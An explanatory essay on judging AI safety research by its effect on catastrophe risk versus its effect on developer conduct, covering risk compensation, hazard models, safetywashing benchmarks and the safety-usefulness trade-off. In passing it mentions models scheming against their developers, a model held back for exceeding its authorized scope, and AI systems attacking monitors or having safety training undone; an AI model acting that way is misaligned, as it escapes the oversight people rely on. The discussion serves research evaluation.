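# How to judge AI safety research: by its effect on risk or by how it changes what developers do

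## Two standards for judging safety research

AI safety research is work meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm. Its main branches are alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a system), and testing and evaluation. A safety research programme is a set of such projects with a shared aim and budget. The harm considered here is catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), treats catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

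Evaluators judge safety research programmes by two standards. Under the risk standard, a programme is good to the extent that it lowers the absolute risk, meaning the probability of the catastrophe itself rather than a benchmark score or a ranking of developers. Under the conduct standard, a programme is good to the extent that it leads AI developers and policymakers to act differently, for instance by holding back a dangerous system or passing a law. The same work can rate differently under the two standards. A better training method may make every system safer but also persuade a company to release a stronger one sooner. A test that exposes a dangerous ability does not remove it, but may lead a company to cancel a release.

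### Who pays and who judges

Governments, AI companies and philanthropists all fund safety research, often together. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is a typical joint fund. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), it had over £27 million for some 60 projects in eight countries, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contribute, so companies whose conduct an evaluator might want to change are helping to fund the research. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Ministers announced a second round for the summer of 2026, but the Institute states on its own page that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

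Philanthropic money is larger. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a staff member of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving expected the organisation to move about $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main funding partner, Good Ventures. Its technical safety team alone made more than $150 million of grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* makes smaller grants, typically between $10,000 and $150,000, to people starting something new.

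Grantmakers do most of the judging, before the research exists. Coefficient Giving's staff draw on what earlier grants did or didn't achieve and on private information about grantees, and they turn down work that falls below a minimum return. MATS notes that they also write assessments of importance (how large a problem is), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how far extra work would help). In its usual form, this method takes everyone else's effort as given, so it accounts for what a developer does today but has no obvious way to account for what the developer will do once it has the research.

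### Direct, behavioural and total effect

A little calculus makes the gap visible. Let R be the absolute risk and S the stock of safety knowledge. Let b stand for behaviour, on a scale where higher means riskier: more systems released, say, or more capable ones. Risk depends on both S and b, and b may itself depend on S, because developers and governments react to what they learn. The chain rule then gives

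dR/dS = ∂R/∂S + (∂R/∂b)(db/dS)

The left-hand side is the total effect, which is how much the absolute risk changes with a little more safety knowledge after everybody has reacted. The term ∂R/∂S is the direct effect, which is how much the risk would change if developers and governments otherwise acted as before. It is negative for a technique that works.

The remaining product is the behavioural effect. Its factor db/dS is how much behaviour changes as safety knowledge grows, and ∂R/∂b is how much a change in behaviour affects risk. If nobody reacts, or if the reaction has no bearing on the catastrophe, the product is zero and only the direct effect remains. If developers take more chances because their systems have become safer, which economists call risk compensation, the product is positive and reduces the gain. If the new knowledge makes people more careful, the product is negative and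 adds to the gain. These changes are relative to what would have happened without the research, which is rarely the same as what happened the year before.

In a hypothetical example, a company deploys an AI system 100 times, and each deployment has a 2 in 1,000 chance of an accident. The expected number of accidents is 0.2. Researchers then find a fix that halves the chance to 1 in 1,000. The direct effect of the fix, with the same 100 deployments, is to reduce expected accidents by 0.1, to 0.1. But the company may respond to the fix by deploying more.

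| Deployments after the fix | Expected accidents | Behavioural effect | Total effect | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 0.25 | +0.15 | +0.05 | 1.5 |

The offset share is the fraction of the research's direct effect that changes in the company's behaviour cancel. At 150 deployments, the extra deployments cancel 0.05 of the 0.1 reduction in expected accidents, so the share is 0.5. At 200 they would cancel the whole reduction, a share of 1. At 250 the share is 1.5, and expected accidents are higher than before the fix. The share can also be negative. If the research had made the company more cautious and it deployed only 80 times, expected accidents would be 0.08 and the share −0.2.

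At this scale, the expected number of accidents differs only slightly from the probability of at least one. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 deployments is 18.1 percent before the fix and 9.5 percent after it. With the fix, the chance rises to 13.9 percent at 150 deployments and 22.1 percent at 250. Using these probabilities, the offset shares are 0.51 and 1.46 instead of 0.5 and 1.5.

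The company in the example could be acting sensibly. At 250 deployments, it gets two and a half times as much use from its system with a quarter more accidents, and it may consider that worthwhile. The risk per deployment, which a laboratory test would measure, has halved in every row. But for a catastrophe that would end the company's business and everyone else's, the total risk is what matters.

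"Absolute risk" can mean either the direct effect or the total effect. Suppose the company has gone to 250 deployments and someone asks whether the fix lowered the absolute risk. An evaluator who means the direct effect will say the risk fell by half, while one who means the total effect will say it rose by a quarter. Both have calculated the probability of an accident correctly. So the advice to "judge research by absolute risk, not by what companies do" is coherent only if it refers to the direct effect. The total effect depends partly on how companies respond to the research, so an evaluator can't calculate it without counting what they do.

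Some funders count the behavioural response as a benefit in itself. When the UK government announced the Alignment Project's grants, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan described lack of trust as a major barrier to the adoption of AI and alignment research as a remedy. In the terms of the example, he hoped deployments would rise. That hope can be reasonable, since wider use of a program that reads medical scans may do a great deal of good and has little to do with losing control of AI. But the same argument applies to the most capable systems, where extra deployments should be counted as a risk as well as a benefit.

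### Three kinds of behaviour

The letter b stands for several decisions at once, and they can move in opposite directions. Three kinds matter most.

One thing developers decide is how capable a system to build and release, when to do so, and who gets access. For example, in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described new safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, including training to refuse harmful cyber requests and monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity. OpenAI planned to release the model soon but to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first. Later that month, it held back the successor, GPT-6.1, because the model did not stay within its authorized scope as well as the company wanted. It also paused training of its most capable systems. In November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that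 OpenAI had resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access and was releasing GPT-6.2 as its most capable model for complex professional work. This sequence is consistent with OpenAI holding back over a safety problem and going ahead once it had stronger safeguards. It is weak evidence that research influenced these decisions, since Bloomberg did not trace either one to a particular finding.

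Another kind is how much money, staff or computing power a developer devotes to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between developing stronger systems (50 percent), serving customers (45 percent) and safety research (5 percent). In the scenario, catastrophe has a 75 percent probability at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, lowers that to 51 percent. If the starting figure is 25 percent, the result is 14 percent. Gan built the scenario from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so these are not estimates of the real danger, but they suggest how much a developer's allocation could matter if safety research is reasonably productive. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured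 to the alignment of superintelligent systems, over four years, and Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Outside research can lead a developer to devote more to safety, or less if it replaces work the developer would have done itself, which economists call crowding out. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company's contribution to the Alignment Project complements internal work, but a funder would want to see the internal budget before relying on that.

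The third kind of behaviour is making rules, whether by governments or by agreement among companies. Rules deserve separate treatment because they also determine how far the other two kinds of behaviour can respond. Gan analyses two proposals. Under compute floors, a developer must give minimum shares of its computing power to customers and to safety research, such as the 70 and 25 percent in the AI Futures Project's example. Under a risk ceiling, the developer slows down just enough to keep the hazard rate, which is the monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, from exceeding a cap such as 1 percent.

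Suppose safety research turns out better than expected. If a law fixes how the developer divides its computing power, new systems arrive on the same dates and the whole gain goes to lowering risk, so the offset share is 0. If the law instead caps the monthly hazard, the developer can legally speed up until the hazard is back at the cap, which would make the offset share for the monthly hazard 1. Overall risk may still fall, because the developer spends fewer months in the dangerous period. The same research can therefore deserve different scores under different laws.

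### Whether behaviour may be held fixed

Once the terms are clear, two disagreements remain. One is whether an evaluator may treat developers' behaviour as fixed and report only the direct effect.

The best reason to judge safety research by its direct effect on risk is that risk compensation can only happen if a developer is already holding back. A developer that builds as fast as it can, with no thought for the danger, has no caution to give up, so a fix just makes its systems safer. Even a cautious developer takes time to respond, and the risk is lower in the meantime. A research team can also measure what its technique does to a model, while forecasting what a company's board will do next year is mostly guesswork.

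But the people who decide on a release usually do so after seeing the safety work, and partly because of it. In simple economic models of a single developer, the offset share can exceed 1 even when the developer makes no error. Some critics go further and argue that safety work with a clear commercial use would have happened anyway, so it contributes almost nothing even before anyone reacts to it.

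The argument depends on whether safety concerns are limiting what developers do, and that changes over time. For a company that was not holding anything back, an offset share near 0 would be a fair starting assumption. That assumption is harder to defend for OpenAI after the autumn of 2026, because the company had scrapped one release and paused training, then moved forward again with new safeguards in place. The delay was modest, at about two months, and involved only one company, but an evaluator who wants to treat developers' behaviour as fixed now needs to justify doing so.

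### Whether conduct may stand in for risk

The other disagreement is about evidence. Many people who use the conduct standard accept that the probability of catastrophe is what ultimately matters, but they watch conduct because they can observe it. "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard," as Gan puts it, and there are no accident statistics for a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Cancelled releases and new laws leave records. Computing power is physical and countable, and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Some of the most useful research may also work only through conduct, by producing warning signs that make people take a danger seriously.

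Developers can act in the same way and still face very different levels of risk. In Gan's scenario, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. That rate depends on a productivity figure fitted to forecasters' judgments. If the research were half as productive, each halving would take 5.8 months, and an observer who counted only computing power could not tell the two cases apart. Gan also notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes systems more capable, and that honest safety work can do both. A company that reports a larger safety budget may therefore have done little more than relabel existing work.

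Even a pause in development, which seems like an unambiguous change in conduct, can affect risk differently depending on how the developer uses it. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger system from the danger of running the existing one. A pause stops the first while it lasts, but the second continues. A developer that spends the pause on safety research may end it with systems that are much safer to extend, whereas one that gives all its spare computing power to customers learns nothing new about safety. An evaluator who credits a programme with "a six-month pause" therefore needs to know how the developer used the pause before estimating the risk.

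## Estimating the effect on risk if nobody changes course

To estimate a programme's direct effect, an evaluator needs at least the probability of catastrophe without the research and the share of that risk the research removes. Nobody has measured either, so the available figures come from people's judgment. The same research can appear to have a large or trivial effect depending on which figures the evaluator uses.

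Aviation regulators have much better information. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals for regulating AI development, notes that US rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can check such a figure against component tests and decades of flights. With AI, a single failure could be irreversible, so the AI Futures Project wants outside assessors to estimate each company's risk in advance. Existing assessments don't do this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has published a risk report on AI companies, but it contains no quantitative estimates.

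Researchers can't yet translate a technique's measured effect on a model into a change in the probability of catastrophe. If a technique halves the rate at which a model answers forbidden requests, the chance of people losing control of AI might fall by half, by a hundredth or not at all, depending on how much such answers would contribute to that loss of control.

### Hazard arithmetic

Adding up the monthly hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year, for example, gives H = 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe during the period is

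P = 1 − e^(−H)

which for H = 0.12 is 11.3 percent. The formula follows from multiplying together the chances of getting through each short interval safely, which gives e^(−H) for the whole period. The answer is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard only matters if the earlier months passed without a catastrophe.

At high levels of risk, the two measures differ widely. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.386, because e^(−1.386) is 0.25. Halving that hazard lowers the probability only to 50 percent.

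| Probability before | Cumulative hazard before | Cumulative hazard after halving | Probability after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 0.693 | 50% | 25 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.144 | 13.4% | 11.6 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.026 | 2.5% | 2.5 |

The technique is equally effective in every row, but it reduces absolute risk ten times as much in the top row as in the bottom one. A claim that some research "halves the risk" is therefore incomplete unless the writer says whether the hazard or the probability halves, and from what starting point.

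Hazards are also easier to combine than probabilities, because you can add the hazards from separate dangers over the same period but can't add their probabilities. If two techniques each halve the hazard and work independently, together they leave a quarter of it.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan uses this arithmetic to model how safety research protects later AI systems. The model covers development from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the first AI to 1 at the second, which takes a developer 18 months at full speed. Gan leaves out rival developers, although competition can change the results.

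The monthly hazard rate, λ, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The terms in brackets describe the danger before any safety research. The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of operating a system of capability F. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger of each further unit of capability. Multiplying it by the speed of development, dF/dt, gives a monthly rate.

If a developer takes twice as long to cover the same range of capability, the total state hazard doubles and the total step hazard stays the same. The delay therefore increases the danger unless the developer learns something useful in the extra time.

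S, the stock of safety knowledge, starts at zero and grows as the developer learns. Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives, so each increase of ln 2 (about 0.693) in S halves the hazard. In the basic model, knowledge gained from an early system applies in full to every later one.

More computing power speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. When safety research gets the usual 5 percent of a developer's computing power, half of the developer's learning needs none of it, because that half can come from watching systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share. Moving all computing power to safety research therefore increases the share 20-fold but the speed of learning only 2.74-fold.

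### Where the productivity figure comes from

Gan still needs a figure for how much a month of safety research achieves, and works backwards to get one. The AI Futures Project had supposed, "for the sake of example", that full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposed that risk caps enforced by outside assessors could reduce this to around 40 percent.

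Gan represents the risk caps as an initial 12-month pause in which safety research continues at its usual share, then solves for the research productivity that gives a 40 percent probability. That probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. The pause itself accounts for 0.018 of that, so the year's research has to cut the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. That multiplies it by 0.356, which requires each month of research to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

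This figure depends heavily on the guess of 40 percent. If the AI Futures Project had written 60 percent instead, the same equation would give about 3.6 percent a month. The length of the takeoff period matters much less. When Gan doubles it to 36 months, the figure is still about 8.1 percent.

The AI Futures Project expected risk caps to allow time for research, and also to encourage safer model designs, closer monitoring and clear authority to withdraw a misbehaving system. Gan attributes the whole improvement to knowledge gained during the pause, which may overstate how productive research is, even if both of the original guesses are right.

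### From 75 percent to 8 percent

In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months of an 18-month period. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. Gan compares this with a cap of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies.

The state hazard would have to fall about 57-fold to meet the cap, which requires 4.05 units of safety knowledge, or 5.8 halvings of the hazard. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction at least 17.2 months. At the usual 5 percent share, a halving takes about eight months and the whole reduction nearly four years.

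The developer also has to build the stronger systems, so Gan designs a policy that does both. For the first year, all computing power goes to safety research. Development then follows its full-speed schedule a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Customers get nothing until month 30. Under this policy, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

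Those two numbers summarise the scenario well, but the difference between them is not the direct effect of safety research, because the developer has also made large changes in its behaviour by delaying its systems for a year and no longer serving customers. The 8 percent risk is also based on research productivity at only 69 percent of its fitted value. At the fitted value, the same policy leaves a 2 percent risk.

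The 8.3 percent monthly reduction is closer to a direct effect. Suppose an outside programme produces as much safety knowledge as the developer's usual research does in a month, the results arrive at the start of the period, and the developer keeps to its full-speed schedule. The cumulative hazard then falls from 1.386 to 1.272, and the probability from 75 to 72 percent. If the programme's results equalled a year of the developer's research, the probability would fall to 39 percent.

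Late results lose little value in this scenario. If the smaller programme delivers at about month 15, when capability is halfway to the final milestone, its results still apply to three quarters of the hazard, so the probability falls to 72.8 percent instead of 72 percent. This assumes the developer can use the results immediately, which may be optimistic with three months left.

Knowledge that no longer applies to stronger systems is a bigger problem. In another version of the model, the developer pauses for a year at the start and moves its development computing power into safety research. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if all the knowledge carries over to later systems, but by 44 points if half of it is lost by the final milestone.

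### Benchmarks as a substitute for risk

Since nobody can observe the hazard, evaluators often look at safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether these benchmarks measure safety separately from general ability. They worried that a company could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and call this progress in safety.

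They first collected the scores of 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's capability score was its value on this combination, which accounted for 71 percent of the variation in scores among the chat models.

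Ren and colleagues then compared the models' capability scores with their safety scores, which were arranged so that a higher number always meant a safer model. For most benchmarks they used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlated with capability to a similar degree was measuring much the same thing. The researchers treated any correlation below 0.4 as low.

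| What the benchmark tests in chat models | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
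| Resisting prompts written to evade safety rules | Human jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. Scores on these would probably have risen anyway as models grew, so a rise is weak evidence of what a safety programme added.

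The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On one general-knowledge test, calibration had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy when measured by RMS calibration error, but 0.96 when measured by the Brier score, another common method. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a model can improve its score by knowing more, without getting any better at judging its own uncertainty.

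A high correlation doesn't prove that a particular technique is useless, because the test compares different models and the technique may still make a real difference to any one of them. An evaluator can check this by running the benchmark on the same model with and without the technique. Ren and colleagues valued such comparisons but found that researchers had often stopped making them. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

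The figures describe models from around 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the correlations can change. Some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured something distinct from general capability, but by 2024 they largely tracked it. Ren and colleagues recommended that new benchmarks be published with their correlation to general capability and that developers regularly reassess existing ones. An evaluator who relies on a benchmark today should ask for a recent correlation figure.

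Even if a benchmark passes the test, its score still has to be converted into an estimate of risk. A benchmark can measure something that is separate from capability but has no bearing on catastrophe. The WMDP result also shows why a single score can mislead. As models improved, they became better at avoiding misconceptions but also contained more information that could help someone build a weapon.

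### Trading misalignment for misuse

Safety research can lower one risk and raise another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue this in *Misalignment or misuse?* about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. Alignment could lower the risk from an AGI with its own goals, which might take control from humanity. But an AGI that reliably does what its operators want would give them enormous power, which they could use to dominate everyone else. People can't carry out a long and complicated plan using a system that ignores their instructions, so alignment makes deliberate misuse more practical.

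Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply the argument to existing techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. In representation engineering, researchers alter a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, for example to make it more honest. The same methods can make a model less honest or stop it from refusing requests. A small amount of further training can undo much of a model's safety training.

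How dangerous this is depends on who has access. Anyone who can use a model can look for prompts that evade its restrictions. Retraining it requires more access, and altering its internal activity requires its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer always has the weights, and anyone else can get them if the developer publishes them.

The evidence that this could lead to catastrophe is limited. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies in which people with access to a language model did not produce significantly more viable plans for a biological attack than people with only the internet. They also cite 2025 company reports suggesting that newer models are more useful for such work. They call their conclusion speculative.

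They also offer several replies to the argument. In principle, a developer could align an AGI with the interests of everyone, so that it would refuse to help one group dominate the rest, but in practice someone with enough access could retrain it. Research on robustness looks more promising. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when people try to manipulate it, and doesn't obviously give anyone finer control over it. Some rules, such as mandatory risk assessments by outsiders, could reduce both dangers.

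One argument is that alignment may be worthwhile even if it always increases the risk of misuse. This holds when it lowers the takeover hazard by more than it raises the misuse hazard. Suppose the cumulative hazard is 0.4 for an AI takeover and 0.1 for misuse, giving a total of 0.5 and a 39 percent probability of catastrophe. If a technique halves the takeover hazard but raises the misuse hazard by half, the total falls to 0.35 and the probability to 30 percent. The misuse hazard would have to triple to cancel the benefit.

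If the starting hazards are reversed, the same technique does more harm than good. Halving a takeover hazard of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.05, while raising a misuse hazard of 0.4 by half adds 0.2. Even a one-eighth increase in the misuse hazard would cancel the benefit. An evaluator therefore needs some view of which danger is larger to judge the trade-off.

The estimate also depends on the definition of catastrophe. Gan's definition covers only loss of human control, so the result would not include an increase in misuse. If an evaluator counts misuse, harm caused by customers belongs in the direct effect, because developers and governments have not changed what they do, but a government's decision to use a more obedient system to seize power belongs in the behavioural effect.

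### What an evaluator can defend

An evaluator can't defend a single number for the direct effect, but can defend a range if each input has a stated source. For the starting probability, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the AI Futures Project's 75 percent as the upper end of a range and 25 percent as a lower case. Gan also cites a 25 percent forecast from Samotsvety Forecasting and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures don't all describe the same event or period. Samotsvety's forecast was for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, whereas the 75 percent applies to an 18-month takeoff. The range therefore reflects both disagreement and differing definitions, and has no statistical confidence level.

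For productivity, an evaluator could use the fitted rate of 8.3 percent a month and the 3.6 percent that follows from a less optimistic guess about risk caps. The table applies each rate to a programme whose results are worth one month of a developer's usual safety research.

| Starting probability of catastrophe | Fall if the programme removes 3.6% of hazard | Fall if it removes 8.3% |
|---|---|---|
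| 75% | 1.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 25% | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 5% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

The largest figure is about 17 times the smallest. Neither column allows for research that fails, so the range should extend to zero unless there is good evidence that the technique works outside the laboratory. It should extend below zero if the technique could plausibly make misuse easier.

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from the starting probability. This uncertainty matters when a funder compares safety research with other uses of the money, such as preventing pandemics. It matters much less when the funder compares two modest programmes that address the same danger, because a higher starting probability increases the value of both by about the same proportion. That choice depends on how much knowledge each programme adds and how well the knowledge carries over to stronger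 systems.

The assumption that a technique's effect will carry over to later models deserves the most attention, because the research is done on today's models but the danger comes mainly from later ones. Researchers can partly test this assumption by taking a technique that works on one generation of models, trying it on the next, and measuring how much of the effect remains.

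## Finding out how developers decide what to adopt

A technique can work on every new generation of models and still not reduce the risk of catastrophe if no developer uses it. Developers adopt safety measures for different reasons, so the same result can be valuable at one company and irrelevant at another. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the developers who might use a technique choose between measures, and what they would have used without the research.

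### The safety-usefulness trade-off

Redwood Research is a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of powerful AI and ways to reduce them. In Redwood's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (June 2026), Buck Shlegeris describes a developer that must give up some usefulness to make its AI safer but will give up only a limited amount. Usefulness can mean several things, but it often means speed. In that sense, a safety measure that slows all of a developer's staff and computers by a fifth reduces usefulness by 20 percent.

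People who want more safety can invent techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness. They can also persuade the developer to accept a larger loss, which Shlegeris calls increasing its safety budget. A small budget allows only measures that reduce usefulness slightly, but a very large one might lead the developer not to train or release a model whose risks it can't control.

The model assumes that the developer spends its budget on the measures that reduce risk most for the resources they use. A hypothetical example shows how much this assumption matters. A company is willing to delay its next AI model by up to five weeks for safety and has four measures to choose from. The last column scores how far each measure would satisfy regulators, journalists and the public.

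| Measure | Delay | Fall in probability of catastrophe | Outside appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | 1 week | 1 point | 1 |
| Training the model against deception | 4 weeks | 2 points | 1 |
| Filtering offensive answers | 1 week | 0.1 points | 5 |
| Publishing an outside laboratory's tests | 4 weeks | 1 point | 4 |

If the company wants to lower the risk as much as possible with a five-week delay, it chooses monitoring and deception training, which lower it by 3 points. If it wants to please outsiders, it chooses the filter and the published tests, which cause the same delay but lower the risk by only 1.1 points.

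Now suppose researchers double the effect of deception training, to 4 points. The efficient company already uses the technique, so it gains 2 points of safety without changing what it does, which is a direct effect. The company that wants to please outsiders doesn't use it and gains nothing. Suppose instead that researchers find a way for outsiders to check whether deception training has worked, and the technique's appeal rises from 1 to 6. The efficient company gains nothing. The other company replaces the published tests with deception training and gains 1 point. That gain is entirely behavioural, since the technique is no better than before.

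### A reasonable developer in a hurry

Shlegeris first used the model for a developer that shares the evaluator's values and beliefs but can't safely wait. It might have a competitor a year behind and think that letting it catch up would be disastrous. Such a developer weighs action risk, the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, against inaction risk, the chance that somebody else causes one while it holds back.

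Better techniques are valuable here because the developer will use them wherever their benefits justify the delay. Evidence about which dangers are real is also valuable. For example, a developer with good evidence about whether its models are scheming (secretly working against the developer) can save its longest delays for cases where scheming is likely.

Another implication is that capabilities research can increase a developer's safety budget, because a developer with a comfortable lead gains less from extra speed and can spend more on safety. Shlegeris expects this effect to be weaker in practice, because advances spread to competitors through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

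He also writes that increasing the safety budget is good in this case. A commenter on the post objected that a perfectly reasonable developer has already set its budget correctly. If a catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it, the developer will accept delay until averting one more unit of action risk would add one unit of inaction risk. Increasing the budget beyond that point makes the world more dangerous.

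In the example above, suppose each week of delay adds 0.4 points of risk from a competitor. Monitoring averts 1 point of risk but adds 0.4 through delay, and deception training averts 2 but adds 1.6, so a reasonable developer adopts both. Publishing outside tests averts 1 point but adds 1.6, so if campaigners persuade the developer to do it, total risk rises by 0.6 points.

The objection is correct on its assumptions, so anyone who credits a programme with making a developer more cautious has to show that the developer wasn't cautious enough already. The commenter thought this was true of the leading companies today, which in practice take on more action risk than the inaction risk they avert. That could change if a company insisted on keeping people in charge of work that AI systems could do more quickly, at a time when delay was the greater danger.

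### A developer that bargains with its staff

Other developers care less about catastrophe than the evaluator does, either because they think it unlikely or because they want other things more, such as revenue. Shlegeris calls this limited political will. Staff who are worried about the risk may still have some power, for instance because they would be hard to replace. In the simplest case, the company agrees to safety measures up to a fixed total cost and lets the staff choose which ones.

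The trade-off model works well here. The staff pick the measures they think reduce risk most for the cost, and because they work at the company, they can check that it keeps its word. A larger budget is also clearly good from their point of view, since the company is giving the danger too little weight.

Whether evidence can increase the budget depends on why the company and its staff disagree. A convincing demonstration may change the mind of a company that underestimates the danger, but it won't sway one that understands the danger and prefers the revenue. In that case, the staff need more bargaining power.

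When a developer will accept only a short delay, the time a technique takes matters as much as its effect. Suppose the company in the example allows only one week of delay. The staff choose monitoring, which lowers the risk by 1 point. Researchers then find a way to do deception training in one week instead of four. The staff switch to it, and the risk falls by 2 points. The gain from the research is 1 point, half the technique's measured effect, because deception training replaced monitoring. An evaluator who tests techniques one at a time would miss this replacement.

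Shlegeris still thinks it reasonably likely that a few people inside AI companies will do a lot to reduce risk, using techniques that require little from the companies. But he has become less keen on this approach and more interested in getting companies to make larger sacrifices. He worries that years of looking for measures companies would find practical have biased him towards what people with little influence can do.

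### A developer under outside pressure

The model fails when a developer adopts safety measures to satisfy people whose beliefs about what is safe differ from its own, such as regulators, the public or its less informed employees. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may not be a measure that works.

The distortion can arise in several ways. Outside assessors have to concentrate on the risks they can explain to their audience, so the company concentrates on those risks too. Legislators have to choose safety measures in advance and favour those an inspector can verify. Companies may also lobby to weaken these measures.

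A law that limited risk would in principle solve the problem, because the company would have to find the cheapest way to actually reduce risk. Shlegeris doubts that governments will pass one that works. He expects AI companies to run something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover each year, which would seem insane to most regulators. If a company like that were found to have met a government's risk limit, he would conclude that someone had measured the risk wrongly.

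Research is most valuable in this case if outsiders can verify the result and if it still works when the company isn't committed to it. This is one reason Shlegeris has favoured AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. Outsiders can test a control system more reliably than they can test whether a model has the right goals. However, a reader of his post pointed out that many monitors can be attacked, and that AI systems that are better at hacking could undo much of the benefit. Control systems may therefore need new tests as AI systems improve.

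Campaigners can respond to such a developer by demanding specific actions. They should then consider how much effort each demand will take to win, which depends on its cost to the company, how easy it is to explain, and who already supports it. They can also try to make the company care more about risk in general, but then they have to stop the company's extra effort from going into measures that only look good.

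It is hard to tell which description fits a developer, partly because several can fit the same company. OpenAI could have held back GPT-6.1 because it had assessed the danger itself or because it was worried about bad publicity. The measures a developer turns down are often more informative than the ones it adopts. If it skips cheap, effective measures that outsiders wouldn't notice and pays for expensive, visible ones, it is probably responding to outside pressure. An evaluator usually needs help from people inside the company to learn which measures it turned down.

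### Whether companies would do the work anyway

Even when a developer adopts a technique, the research deserves little credit if the developer would soon have produced something similar. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a strong version of this argument. AI companies have commercial reasons to invest in safety, since accidents damage their brands and lead to lawsuits and regulation. A company will therefore fund safety work until another dollar for safety brings the same commercial return as another dollar for capabilities. If outsiders do some of the commercially useful safety work, the company does less.

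A little algebra helps here. Let s be the company's own safety work and x the outside work, measured in the same units and equally useful to the company. The commercial value of safety is V(s + x), which rises more slowly as the total grows. If another dollar spent on capabilities always returns r, the company stops spending on safety when

V′(s + x) = r

where V′ is the return on one more dollar of safety work. Only one total satisfies the equation. If that total is 100 units and outsiders supply 30, the company produces 70. If outsiders supply 40, it produces 60. Outside work crowds out the company's own work completely, and the offset share is 1 although nobody has become more reckless.

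Outside safety work only partly crowds out a company's own if the return on capabilities also falls as the company spends more on them, because the company then moves some of the money it saves back into safety. If the two returns fall equally fast, each dollar of outside work displaces 50 cents of the company's own safety spending. But safety budgets are small compared with capabilities budgets, so moving a few million dollars would hardly change the return on capabilities, and crowding out would be nearly complete.

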